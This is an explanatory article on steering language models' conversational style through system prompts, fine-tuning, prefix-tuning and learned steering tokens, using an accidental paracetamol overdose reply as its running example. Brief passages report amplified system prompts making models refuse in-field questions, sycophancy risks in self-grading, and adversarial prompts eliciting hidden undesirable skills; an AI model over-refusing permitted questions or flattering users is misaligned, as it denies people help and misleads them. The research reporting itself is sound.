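# Controlling how language models interact: prefix-tuning, control tokens and preference fine-tuning

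## What interaction style is and where it can be set

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies train these models further to make chat assistants that answer users' messages. Interaction style is how a model deals with the user: its tone, the length of its answers, how direct it is, how much it hedges, how readily it defers, and whether it asks questions before answering. Style is separate from task completion, which is whether the answer is right and does the job, so two assistants can give the same correct information in very different styles.

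An adult writes late in the evening: "I meant to take two paracetamol and took three. They're the 500 mg ones. I'm scared I've damaged my liver." *Paracetamol*, a page from Ireland's public health service, the HSE, gives the facts an answer needs. An adult can usually take up to eight of these tablets in 24 hours. Taking one or two extra by accident is unlikely to do harm if the total stays within that limit, but the person should then wait at least 24 hours before taking any more. Anyone who has taken more than eight in 24 hours should get medical advice immediately, even if they feel well, because liver damage can appear late. The four answers below all include these facts.

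| Style | Answer |
|---|---|
| Warm | "That's an easy mistake to make, and no wonder it frightened you. One extra tablet is unlikely to harm you, as long as you've had no more than eight in the past 24 hours. Leave paracetamol alone for the next 24 hours. If it turns out you've had more than eight, please ring a doctor or a poisons line straight away, even if you feel fine." |
| Brief | "Harm is unlikely if your 24-hour total is eight or fewer. No more paracetamol for 24 hours. Over eight: ring a doctor or poisons line now, even if you feel well." |
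| Firm | "Take no more paracetamol for 24 hours. Count every tablet you have had since this time yesterday. If the count is above eight, ring a doctor or poisons line now, however well you feel. If it is eight or below, the extra tablet is unlikely to have harmed you." |
| Asks first | "How many have you had since this time yesterday, and does that include any cold or flu remedy with paracetamol in it? If the total is eight or fewer, harm is unlikely, and you should take no more for 24 hours. If it is over eight, ring a doctor or poisons line now, even if you feel well." |

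An answer that begins with a question is hard to classify. A habit of asking is part of how a model deals with people, but here the user's reply could change the advice. HSE lists cold remedies that contain paracetamol, liver problems and a body weight under 50 kg among the things to check, and a frightened person may have thought of none of them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction (OpenAI, 2025). It counts a wrong medication dose as an error of execution, and it recommends clarifying questions where the model may have misread what the user wants. An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, has separate headings for conversational warmth and formatting.

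Researchers have divided style into narrower traits. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how well models adapt to individual users, uses nine dimensions, including directness, formality, response length and preference for clarification. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses traits that a judge can check in a single answer: explicitly empathetic language, a decisive tone, frequent hedging words, and an opening that praises the user's question. Hedging shows how hard it can be to separate style from content. Removing "unlikely" from any of the four answers, so that the extra tablet "has not harmed you", makes the tone firmer but also changes the medical claim that HSE makes.

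Commercial products tend to assume that changing a model's style leaves its capabilities intact. ChatGPT has had user settings for warmth and enthusiasm since December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, says the settings change how responses feel but not what the model can do, and offers no measurements. The page's sample answers to a request for job interview tips cast some doubt on that claim, because the less warm one recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, and the warmer one leaves both out.

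### From context to answer

Where a developer can intervene depends on how a model produces text. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position using information from earlier positions.

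Attention is the part of a layer that moves this information. From the vector at position $i$ the layer computes three others, by multiplying it with three learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position up to and including $i$, and turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

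Here $d$ is the length of a key vector. The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values, where each value's weight depends on the key at the same position. Real models run many such computations in parallel in every layer.

At the end of the stack the model converts the last position's vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_t$. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, write the final step as

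$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and softmax is the same operation that turned attention scores into proportions. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Style therefore comes in one token at a time. An answer that opens with "That's an easy mistake" also makes further kindness more probable, because the opening is now part of the context for everything after it.

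The weights are the numbers in all those matrices and in the embedding table. Training adjusts them. A frozen model is one whose weights stay put while a developer trains something outside them. The plainest way to change the weights is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the developer collects messages $x$ with model answers $y$, and training lowers

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which amounts to making each token of the example answers more probable. Nothing in this formula separates the tokens that carry the tone from the tokens that carry the dose. If warm example answers also happen to be vaguer about numbers, training pushes toward the vagueness just as hard.

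Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of compute. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition $BA$, giving $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. It counts as a form of fine-tuning because the sum still acts as a changed weight matrix.

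The system prompt, a text instruction that the deployer places before the conversation, can set style without any training. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces some typical examples. A "warm and supportive" prompt instructs the model to speak with kindness and patience, while a "professional" one instructs it to answer directly, without filler, and to ask brief questions when something is unclear. The prompt works through attention. In every layer, its tokens supply keys and values that all later positions can use.

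### Three places to set a style

If an instruction affects the answer only through the vectors its words produce, a developer can keep the model frozen and learn those vectors directly instead of writing the words. The learned vectors can be added to the input embeddings, as a soft prompt, or used as keys and values in every attention layer, as a prefix. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) train one input vector for each instruction. Part of their argument is that a deployer who wants any combination of $N$ behaviours would need up to $2^N$ fine-tuned models, whereas $N$ vectors and a way of combining them might be enough.

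Developers can also control style with labels, called control tokens. They mark each training answer with, say, a verbosity score and train the weights on the answers and labels together, so that the same label later produces the same trait. A control token sits in the input like any other text, but its meaning is stored in the weights, so a label that wasn't in the training data has no dependable effect.

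The developer can instead put the style into the weights, so that no signal is needed at the time of use. SFT on warm answers does this, and so does preference fine-tuning, which learns from judgements of which of two answers is better (RLHF and DPO are the usual methods). The style then becomes the model's default until someone trains it again or swaps the LoRA addition. A developer can also alter the weights without training. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) averages the difference that a style instruction makes to a model's internal activations to get a direction, then builds that direction into the weight matrices.

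### The system prompt as the baseline

All of these require data, computing time or access to the model's internals. A system prompt takes only a sentence or two to write, so a learned method has to beat it to be worth using, and that is harder than the literature sometimes suggests. Xu and Sheng compared methods on Llama-3-8B across eight styles, including happy, concise, French and rap. GPT-4, as judge, found the requested style in 99% of answers under a system prompt, 95% under their weight edit at its best setting and 82% after DPO. In their discussion, they credit the edit with higher adherence than the system prompt, but their results table shows the opposite. These styles are easy to spot, and the judge had instructions to answer "no" only when a response clearly lacked the style, so the scores are generous for every method.

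The best-known weakness of written instructions is that rewording them can change the result even when the meaning stays the same. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) calls models extremely sensitive to such changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites Sclar and colleagues, who found a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, and Cao and colleagues, who found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

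These measurements are from 2024 and may well overstate the problem for newer models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Rigid answer matching, for instance, marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. Larger models also seem to be more robust, according to earlier work cited in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026). In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), where models predicted people's answers to survey questions, rewording the system prompt made little difference, although a prompt that asked for inconsistent answers did change the results.

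But all of these results concern answers to tests or surveys. It is reasonable to infer that style instructions are fragile in the same way, but none of these results measure whether "be kind" and "use a warm tone" produce equally warm replies.

There is better evidence for a different weakness, which is that a prompt may not override the model's trained defaults. Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to play a student who is poor at maths, and it still got 91% of a set of school maths problems right. They also asked five models to write like people of given ages, from six to twenty-five, and the text missed the target reading level by 1.7 to 3.4 school grades on average, depending on the model. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, also reports that models follow them less reliably in long or conflicting contexts. Xu and Sheng demonstrate an extreme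 case, using a window of 8,192 tokens and discarding the oldest text first. The system prompt itself dropped out at about the 36th turn, and the style disappeared with it. A deployer could prevent that particular failure by always keeping the instruction in the window.

### What a better method would have to show

A style is of little use if it appears only on messages like those in the training data. A model that learned patience from customer-service conversations, for example, should also be patient with the person who took three tablets. Tests of this should include the written instruction for comparison, because unfamiliar cases may be harder for any method. Radevski and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to satisfy two checkable requirements at once, such as a language and a word count. On pairs that the learned vectors had met in training, the vectors succeeded 90.9% of the time and written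 instructions 90.7%. On pairs with at least one requirement that had been absent from the training on combinations, the vectors fell to 76.9%. Written instructions, which involved no such training, fell to 71.8%, so the new pairs must have been harder in themselves, and the vectors' drop alone does not show a failure to generalise. Separately trained LoRA additions, merged for each pair, fell from 81.5% to 44.8%. The experiment tested new combinations of requirements, not tone or unfamiliar subjects.

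Setting a style through the system prompt may also change other behavior. *PersonaFactory* (2026) tested models on 200 conversations whose system prompts contained a checkable rule, such as a limit of three sentences or a ban on Markdown formatting. Models obeyed the rule 86% of the time, but only 58% of the time when a style description was added below the system prompt. Moving the system prompt to the end as an explicit override raised compliance only to 66%. Part of the drop may have occurred because some styles presumably called for the length or formatting that the rule forbade.

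Xu and Sheng's weight edit lowered Llama-3-8B's score by less than one point on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but by 3.4 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They suggest that the edit makes the model slightly more likely to assert unverified claims.

Strengthening an instruction can do damage too. Dong and colleagues amplify a system prompt by computing the logits twice, once with the custom prompt and once with a default one, and adding the difference back in:

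$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})\big)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual. At $\alpha = 2$ the model playing a weak maths student finally performed like one, with 11% of its answers right. But the same setting also unintentionally lowered the model's accuracy as a strong student from 92.5% to 75.5%. In another of their tests, the system prompt confined a model to one field, such as medicine, and instructed it to refuse everything else. Amplification increased refusals of off-topic questions, but it also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse questions within its field. The model accepted 98.9% of these at normal strength, 72.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and 43.9% at $\alpha = 2$. Acceptance falls for all five models in Dong and colleagues' table, although they describe it as stable.

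## How prefix-tuning steers a frozen model

With prefix-tuning, a developer trains the keys and values that a system prompt's words would otherwise supply, instead of searching for the right words. Li and Liang (2021) introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning* for GPT-2 and BART, two language models that are tiny by present standards. They wanted a lightweight way to adapt one model to many writing tasks, and they did not test conversational style.

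### Training and storing a prefix

The developer first chooses a number of prefix positions, say 20. Each position gets one key and one value in every layer. These vectors sit to the left of the user's message, and every later token can attend to them as if 20 earlier words had produced them. Li and Liang write $h_i$ for all the keys and values at position $i$, and define

$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

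where $P_\theta$ is a table of trainable numbers with one row per prefix position, $z_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\phi$ stands for the frozen weights. The model computes everything outside the prefix in the usual way, but from a context that now includes the prefix.

Prefix-tuning uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, with the prefix added to the context. For each example, the developer backpropagates through the frozen layers to find how each number in the prefix should change, and updates only $\theta$. As before, the loss does not separate tone from content.

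Li and Liang found that adjusting $P_\theta$ directly was unstable. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values, and was slightly worse on average. They therefore produced the table from a narrower one, $P'_\theta$, by way of a small neural network:

$$P_\theta[i] = \mathrm{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i])$$

Training adjusts the network and the narrow table. Afterwards the developer computes the prefix once, saves it and discards the network and table. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why training the prefix indirectly helps. The network ties together the key and value vectors at each position, and the paper shows that tied vectors take fewer examples to learn than independent ones. When data was limited, Li and Liang also got better results by starting from the activations of real words than from random numbers,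 even when the words were as irrelevant as "elephant".

What remains on disk is the original model and a small file for each task or style. For a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 20 prefix positions, the file holds

$$32 \times 20 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 = 5{,}242{,}880$$

numbers, where the 2 stands for a key and a value. (Many newer models use keys and values narrower than the model itself, which shrinks the prefix in proportion.) The prefix is as large as 80 LoRA additions of inner width 8 to 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, so its size is no great advantage over LoRA. Li and Liang point to a different one, which is that a server can process many users' requests in a single batch, each with its own prefix, because the model in the middle is the same for all of them. A deployer could give every user a separate style this way, and delete it by deleting a file.

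Prompt tuning is a lighter relative of prefix-tuning that learns only a soft prompt at the input, from which the frozen layers compute all the keys and values. A soft prompt of 20 positions has $20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920$ numbers, one sixty-fourth as many as the prefix. Li and Liang tested this restriction on turning a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. The full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with sentences that people wrote, while soft prompts of ten and twenty positions scored 62.2 and 61.9. The model had 345 million weights, and the gap may be different in one a hundred times larger. Soft prompts have since had serious uses, including in the medical model Med-PaLM.

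Even a soft prompt can make a model produce outputs that prompts made of words do not. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively.

On full training sets, Li and Liang's prefixes roughly matched full fine-tuning at describing tables and fell a little short at summarising news. Their results on unfamiliar subjects are more interesting, because a style has to work there too. They trained on nine categories of facts from a dataset called WebNLG and tested on five others. On the new categories, full fine-tuning of the medium-sized GPT-2 scored 27.7 BLEU and a prefix scored 45.6. With the large GPT-2, the scores were 43.1 and 47.7, which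 narrowed the gap from almost 18 points to less than 5. Adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, did as well as prefixes. The benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the weights alone rather than from prefixes in particular, and it may be small in models that fine-tuning damages less. Li and Liang call the reason an open question.

### What a prefix does inside a layer

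The attention formula shows what a prefix can and cannot do. Let $k^P_m$ and $v^P_m$ be the learned key and value at prefix position $m$. With $p$ prefix positions, the output at text position $i$ becomes

$$\tilde{o}_i = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{p} e^{q_i \cdot k^P_m/\sqrt{d}}\, v^P_m + \sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\, v_j}{\sum_{m=1}^{p} e^{q_i \cdot k^P_m/\sqrt{d}} + \sum_{j \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

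Call the prefix's share of the denominator $\lambda_i$. Then the same expression is

$$\tilde{o}_i = (1-\lambda_i)\, o_i + \lambda_i\, o^P_i$$

where $o_i$ is the attention output over the text alone and $o^P_i$ is the attention output over the prefix alone. Petrov and colleagues derive this split and credit He and colleagues with a similar analysis from 2021.

Suppose the exponentials for the prefix add up to 2 and those for the text add up to 6, with 4 for the word "three" and 2 for the word "tablets". Then $\lambda = 2/8 = 0.25$, and the output is three quarters text and one quarter prefix. The two words get 67% and 33% of the attention without the prefix, and 50% and 25% with it. Both lose a quarter of their attention, but "three" still gets twice as much as "tablets". If a coordinate is 0.4 in the text output and 2 in the prefix's value, it becomes $0.75 \times 0.4 + 0.25 \times 2 =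 0.8$ in the new output.

The prefix pushes the output toward a learned vector, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly. The strength can differ from one token to the next because $\lambda_i$ depends on the query at that position. A prefix of length one always pushes toward the same vector. A longer prefix could in principle push toward different mixtures of its values for different inputs, but Petrov and colleagues found that in trained prefixes, the split of attention among the prefix positions was nearly constant across texts.

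They suspect that using one learned vector for two purposes creates a conflict. In their version of the method, the vector at each position passes through the layer's own key and value matrices, so the same numbers determine both how much attention the position attracts and what it adds to the output. Learning keys and values separately would avoid that conflict. But Le and colleagues found that some tie between the two makes learning easier, so it isn't obvious that separating them would help.

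### Eliciting a skill and teaching a new one

The arithmetic with "three" and "tablets" holds in general. A prefix changes the attention from position $i$ to text position $j$ from $a_{ij}$ to $(1-\lambda_i)\,a_{ij}$, with the same factor for every $j$. So within a layer, no prefix can change the relative attention that a position gives to different parts of the text. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys.

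Petrov and colleagues tested whether this matters in very small models. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning achieved 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, but descending order requires attending to the largest first.

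By contrast, prefix-tuning worked well when the model had already learned the skill. They trained another small model to sort in ascending order, sort in descending order, add one and add two. Nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted, so the model picked among them more or less at random. Training a separate prefix for each task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. They think the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel, and the prefix steers the rest of the network toward one of them.

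Prefixes could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model with the same training, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, which the model had never seen as a single task. But prefix-tuning reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a smaller model, LoRA learned this counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain the failure.

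The first reply to this argument is that real models have many layers. A prefix in layer one changes that layer's outputs, and those outputs determine the queries and keys in layer two. Leaving out the components between the layers, and writing $\mu$ for the value vector of a one-position prefix and $H$ for layer two's combined query and key matrices, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ in layer two is proportional to

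$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\, \mu^\top H \mu + \lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\, o_i^\top H \mu + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\, \mu^\top H o_j + (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\, o_i^\top H o_j$$

Relative attention over the text can now change. The third term can make every later position attend more to a token such as "scared". But only the last term relates the content of one token to the content of another, and the prefix can only scale that term. Petrov and colleagues conclude that depth loosens this limit but doesn't remove it. They also concede that they mostly studied toy problems. In the revised abstract of April 2024, they softened their description of prefixes from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning to "potentially less expressive".

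A second group of replies seems to contradict the limit. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate any function from a broad class of smooth mappings between sequences. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves a stronger result, that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* goes further, showing that one finite transformer can carry out any computation, given the right prompt.

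These are existence proofs for models with suitable weights. With some other weights, every prefix fails. For example, if a frozen layer multiplies everything by zero, no vector in the context can restore the information. A review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), notes that the single-head proof comes with no optimisation or experiments and does not imply that a developer could learn the required prefix in practice. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) objects to the whole line of work because nobody has shown that training produces such weights. The theorems and these objections can both be right, since the theorems assume a model chosen to suit the prefix, while a developer has to take the model as it is.

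*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor. The model starts with some probability on each kind of text in its training data and updates those probabilities as it reads. A prompt or a prefix acts as evidence about which kind of text this is. That evidence can make a possibility more likely if the model already allows for it, but for some target tasks no prompt or prefix is enough, and the developer has to change the weights.

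This limit should matter little for most interaction styles. A chat model has read a great deal of kind, curt, formal and hesitant writing, so a prefix for one of those tones only has to select it. A habit that requires relating parts of the message in an unfamiliar way is harder to produce with a prefix. One example might be noticing that someone has given a number of tablets but no time span, and asking about it, if the model does not already do this under some instruction. None of the experiments above tested tone, so this is an extrapolation from sorting digits. The limit also gives a deployer no reason to prefer a written prompt, because any system prompt corresponds to some prefix and has the same limit.

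A prefix that selects one style can suppress other skills while it is in place. In the four-task experiment, the prefix for ascending order reduced accuracy on the other three tasks from about 25% to zero. That was the purpose there, but a prefix for warmth that suppressed careful arithmetic would work by the same mechanism. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, and Petrov and colleagues count it as an advantage that methods of this kind do not destroy the model's skills. Unwanted styles are equally easy to select if the model has them. Petrov and colleagues infer from successful adversarial prompts that current alignment training hides undesirable skills without removing them.

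### Prefixes for particular attributes

An ordinary prefix is the same for every input. A deployer who wants to choose among several styles could train one for each, but then every prefix would have to learn the task from scratch. Clive, Cao and Rei (2021), in *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, split the two jobs. One shared prefix $P$ serves the task, and each label $g$ of an attribute has a short prefix $C_g$ of its own. In every layer the keys become

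$$K'' = [\,C_{g,K};\ P_K;\ K\,]$$

and the values likewise. Training shows the model examples with their labels, and each example adjusts the shared prefix and the one for its label. All the prefixes pass through the same small stabilising networks. When Clive and colleagues gave the attribute prefixes separate networks, learning became unstable. The attention output now has three parts, for the text, the task and the attribute, whose shares add up to one.

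The gains over a plain prefix were modest. On DART, a collection of table descriptions from six sources, fine-tuning the language model T5-large gave 50.66 BLEU, a plain prefix 51.20, and a prefix with an extra part for the source 51.95. On WebNLG, where the label was the subject category, the extra part added 0.2 points overall and nothing on categories absent from training. The attribute closest to conversational style was length. In experiments on simplifying sentences, Clive and colleagues sorted examples by the ratio of output length to input length, in steps of 0.05, and trained a prefix for each step. Their other attributes were things like the section of the BBC website an article came from. The design could plausibly work for tone, but they did not test this.

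Another option is to train the prefixes for different styles against each other. In this contrastive training, the developer takes a warm example answer $y$ and adds to the usual loss a term such as

$$-\log \frac{p(y \mid x, P_{\text{warm}})}{p(y \mid x, P_{\text{warm}}) + p(y \mid x, P_{\text{curt}})}$$

The term is 0.69 when the answer is equally probable under both prefixes, and it falls to 0.22 when the answer is four times as probable under the warm one. Words that are equally likely under both prefixes cancel out of the fraction. So when the warm and curt examples state the same dose in the same way, the term trains the prefixes to differ in tone and not in dose, which the ordinary loss cannot do. The examples have to be well matched, however, because the term also reinforces any differences in content.

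Both approaches need labelled examples. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, do without them and use the model's own judgement. Their method, SelfControl, first lets the model answer a message, then appends a question such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" and reads off the probabilities of the two replies. The score is

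$$S = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

so a model that gives 6% to "Yes" and 2% to "No" scores 0.75, even if it would most likely have said something else. SelfControl then calculates how $S$ would change with each key and value that the model computed for the original message, moves those vectors a small step in the direction that raises $S$, and generates new answers. It keeps the best of them and repeats.

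This is slow because it repeats the search for every message. Cai and colleagues therefore run the search on a set of messages, keep the high-scoring runs, and train a prefix, which they call a prefix controller, to reproduce the internal vectors those runs found. Training reduces the mean squared difference between these vectors and the ones the model computes with the prefix. At the input layer, the prefix starts from a neutral sentence, "You are an assistant." The finished controller adds almost no delay, and a deployer can combine several, for example to make answers both happier and calmer.

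SelfControl comes closest to testing tone directly. Cai and colleagues used messages designed around anger, fear, happiness, surprise and disgust. For each emotion, they trained the prefix on a hundred messages and evaluated it on another hundred, with GPT-3.5 rating the emotion in the answers. They report improvements of 4% to 10% over the best earlier methods. The training and evaluation messages came from the same datasets, so the test does not show whether the tone would carry over to other subjects, for example medical questions. The emotion ratings also do not show whether an answer suited the user. In one of the paper's examples, the user mentions that a favourite corner shop has new owners, and the original answer treats this as sad news. A happier answer would get a better rating, but a user who liked the old owners might prefer the sad one.

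Letting a model grade itself also carries some risk. Cai and colleagues list known flaws of self-evaluation, including sycophancy, and argue that reading two probabilities generally avoids them. The separate rating by GPT-3.5 gives some protection against a prefix that has only learned to produce a "Yes".

### Prefix-tuning since 2025

Researchers still study prefix-tuning, often to replace part of it. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) credits it with good results when examples are scarce, but proposes moving the learned numbers out of the attention heads and into a separate matrix, where they don't compete with the text for weight. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) summarises the reason for such a redesign as a trade-off between the prefix's influence and fidelity to the input. The formula with $\lambda$ shows this trade-off. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the text keeps three quarters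 of its weight, and at $\lambda = 0.8$ it keeps a fifth, so a developer who strengthens a style this way also weakens the influence of the user's text.

Much of the recent work with "prefix" in its name is about methods other than prefix-tuning. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, for example, describes one method that fine-tunes a model on only the first few tokens of its answers, and another that starts training runs from the opening of a demonstration. Both methods use ordinary text as the prefix and change the model's weights.

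Prefix-tuning in the original sense is also still used as one option among several. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026), on adapting models across organisations that keep their data separate, describes it as highly efficient but difficult to design for complex tasks. According to the paper, its performance depends on the length of the prefix and the size of the network that produces it.

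Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a closer descendant of prefix-tuning in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They add one learned vector to the model's activations in a single layer, at only a few tokens of the prompt and none of the generated answer. As with a prefix, the effect comes mainly from later tokens attending to the changed keys and values, but here those keys and values belong to real words. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, this did better than adding the vector at every token. It also struck a better balance between general ability and resistance to attempts to suppress the concept. In Qwen2.5-32B, the effect could survive about a thousand tokens of added context. The concepts were subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge, not ways of treating a user.

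None of this work reports a deployed assistant that gets its tone from a prefix, and nobody seems to have compared prefixes with the other methods of style control on equal terms. Using a prefix also requires inserting vectors into every layer of the model, which a customer with only a text interface cannot do. Steering tokens, the single learned vectors that Radevski and colleagues trained for individual instructions, require less access because they enter only at the input.

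## Putting a style instruction into a single learned token

A style instruction such as "answer as concisely as possible" is only a few tokens long, but a deployed model must process it again in every conversation. Early work on compressing instructions aimed to reduce this repeated processing. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) begins with an early ChatGPT system prompt that asks for conciseness twice, and proposes replacing the words with gist tokens.

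Gisting inserts a gist token between the instruction and the user's input, then fine-tunes the model with attention masked so that no token after the gist token can attend to anything before it. The instruction can affect the answer only through the keys and values at the gist token, so the model learns to compress the instruction into them. A developer can then store those keys and values and use them in place of the instruction, as a prefix one position long. The fine-tuned model can compute such a prefix from a new instruction without further training.

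One gist token worked about as well as several. ChatGPT compared answers produced with gist tokens to those of a model that could attend to the full instruction, so a win rate of 50% would mean no loss in quality. LLaMA-7B scored 49.7% on new instructions from the same collection as the training data and 45.8% on a separate set written by people. The method cut computation by up to 40% but running time by only 4.2%. It also changes the model's weights, so it can't be used with a frozen model.

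### Training a steering token

To make a steering token for "Answer in French", Radevski and colleagues run the same frozen model twice on the same question. In the first run, called the teacher, the written instruction follows the question. In the second, called the student, one trainable vector takes the instruction's place. Both runs then read the same example answer, and the loss compares their probabilities for the next token at each position:

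$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}) = \sum_{t} P_{\text{teacher}}(t)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(t)}{P_{\text{student}}(t)}$$

This is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the teacher gives "Oui" 80% and "Yes" 20%. A student that gives "Oui" 20% and "Yes" 80% has a loss of 0.83, and a student that gives each 50% has a loss of 0.19.

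Radevski and colleagues divide the logits by 10 before computing the probabilities. With two tokens, this turns probabilities of 99% and 1% into 61% and 39%, so the student also has to match the teacher's scores for unlikely tokens. Training changes only the new vector, which has 4,096 numbers in a model of width 4,096, compared with 5.2 million for the 20-position prefix in the earlier example.

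Each token is trained on 50,000 questions, with example answers from a larger model, Qwen3-30B. The teacher's instruction varies at random among ten wordings, such as "Reply in French" and "Use French for your response", so that the vector does not depend on one phrasing.

For style, this loss has an advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning because its target is the model's own behaviour under the instruction. If "be warm" doesn't change the dose the model states, a token that imitates the instruction perfectly won't change it either. But the token also copies side effects, so if the written instruction makes the model vaguer about numbers, the token will too.

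For a single requirement, a learned token works about as well as a written instruction. Qwen3-8B met the requirement 92.0% of the time with the token and 91.7% with the instruction, and Llama3-8B did so 91.1% and 90.4% of the time, respectively. A large gain would be surprising, since the loss only rewards imitating the instructed model. The word nearest to the French token in embedding space is "French", but this is weak evidence about what training put into the token, because each token starts as the average of the embeddings of its instruction's words.

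### Combining instructions with a composition token

A deployer may want an answer that is both in French and under 50 words. Simply placing the two steering tokens next to each other works poorly, so Radevski and colleagues train one more vector, the composition token, to go between them. The student's input becomes

$$[\,E_x,\; e_{b_i},\; e_{\text{and}},\; e_{b_j}\,]$$

where $E_x$ stands for the embeddings of the user's message, $e_{b_i}$ and $e_{b_j}$ are the two steering tokens, and $e_{\text{and}}$ is the composition token. The teacher gets both instructions in words, and the loss is the same as before. The model and the steering tokens stay frozen during this stage. Training therefore can't improve a pair by adjusting the French token, and has to find one vector that helps with every pair.

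There is a risk that this vector drifts toward one of the steering tokens and favours that requirement. To prevent this, the loss includes a penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{b} \cos^2(e_{\text{and}}, e_b)$$

which is zero when the composition token is at right angles (orthogonal) to every steering token in the training set. Radevski and colleagues call the penalty critical, but how much it helps depends on the starting point. When the composition token started as the embedding of the word "and", the penalty raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs from 55.2% to 70.8%. When it started at zero, as in their standard method, accuracy rose only from 66.9% to 69.1%, and a penalty at half the usual strength did slightly worse than none.

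The experiments cover 15 behaviours: answering in one of five languages, within one of four word ranges, in lower, upper or title case, or in a set number of sentences. The composition token is trained on eleven of these, leaving out German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. Each of those four still has its own trained steering token, so they test whether the composition token can combine steering tokens that were absent from its training. It is trained only on pairs, so combinations of three behaviours are also absent from its training.

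Radevski and colleagues used models of 3 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM, OLMo and Gemma families. They tested each combination of behaviours, in every possible order, on 1,000 new questions and counted an answer as correct only if it met all the requirements. The main baseline was the written instructions, given one after another. They also trained a separate LoRA addition for each behaviour and merged these by randomly dropping some of their weights, rescaling the rest and averaging. They tested activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations while it runs, by summing one direction per behaviour. LM-Steer, a similar method, transforms the vectors just before the model computes its logits.

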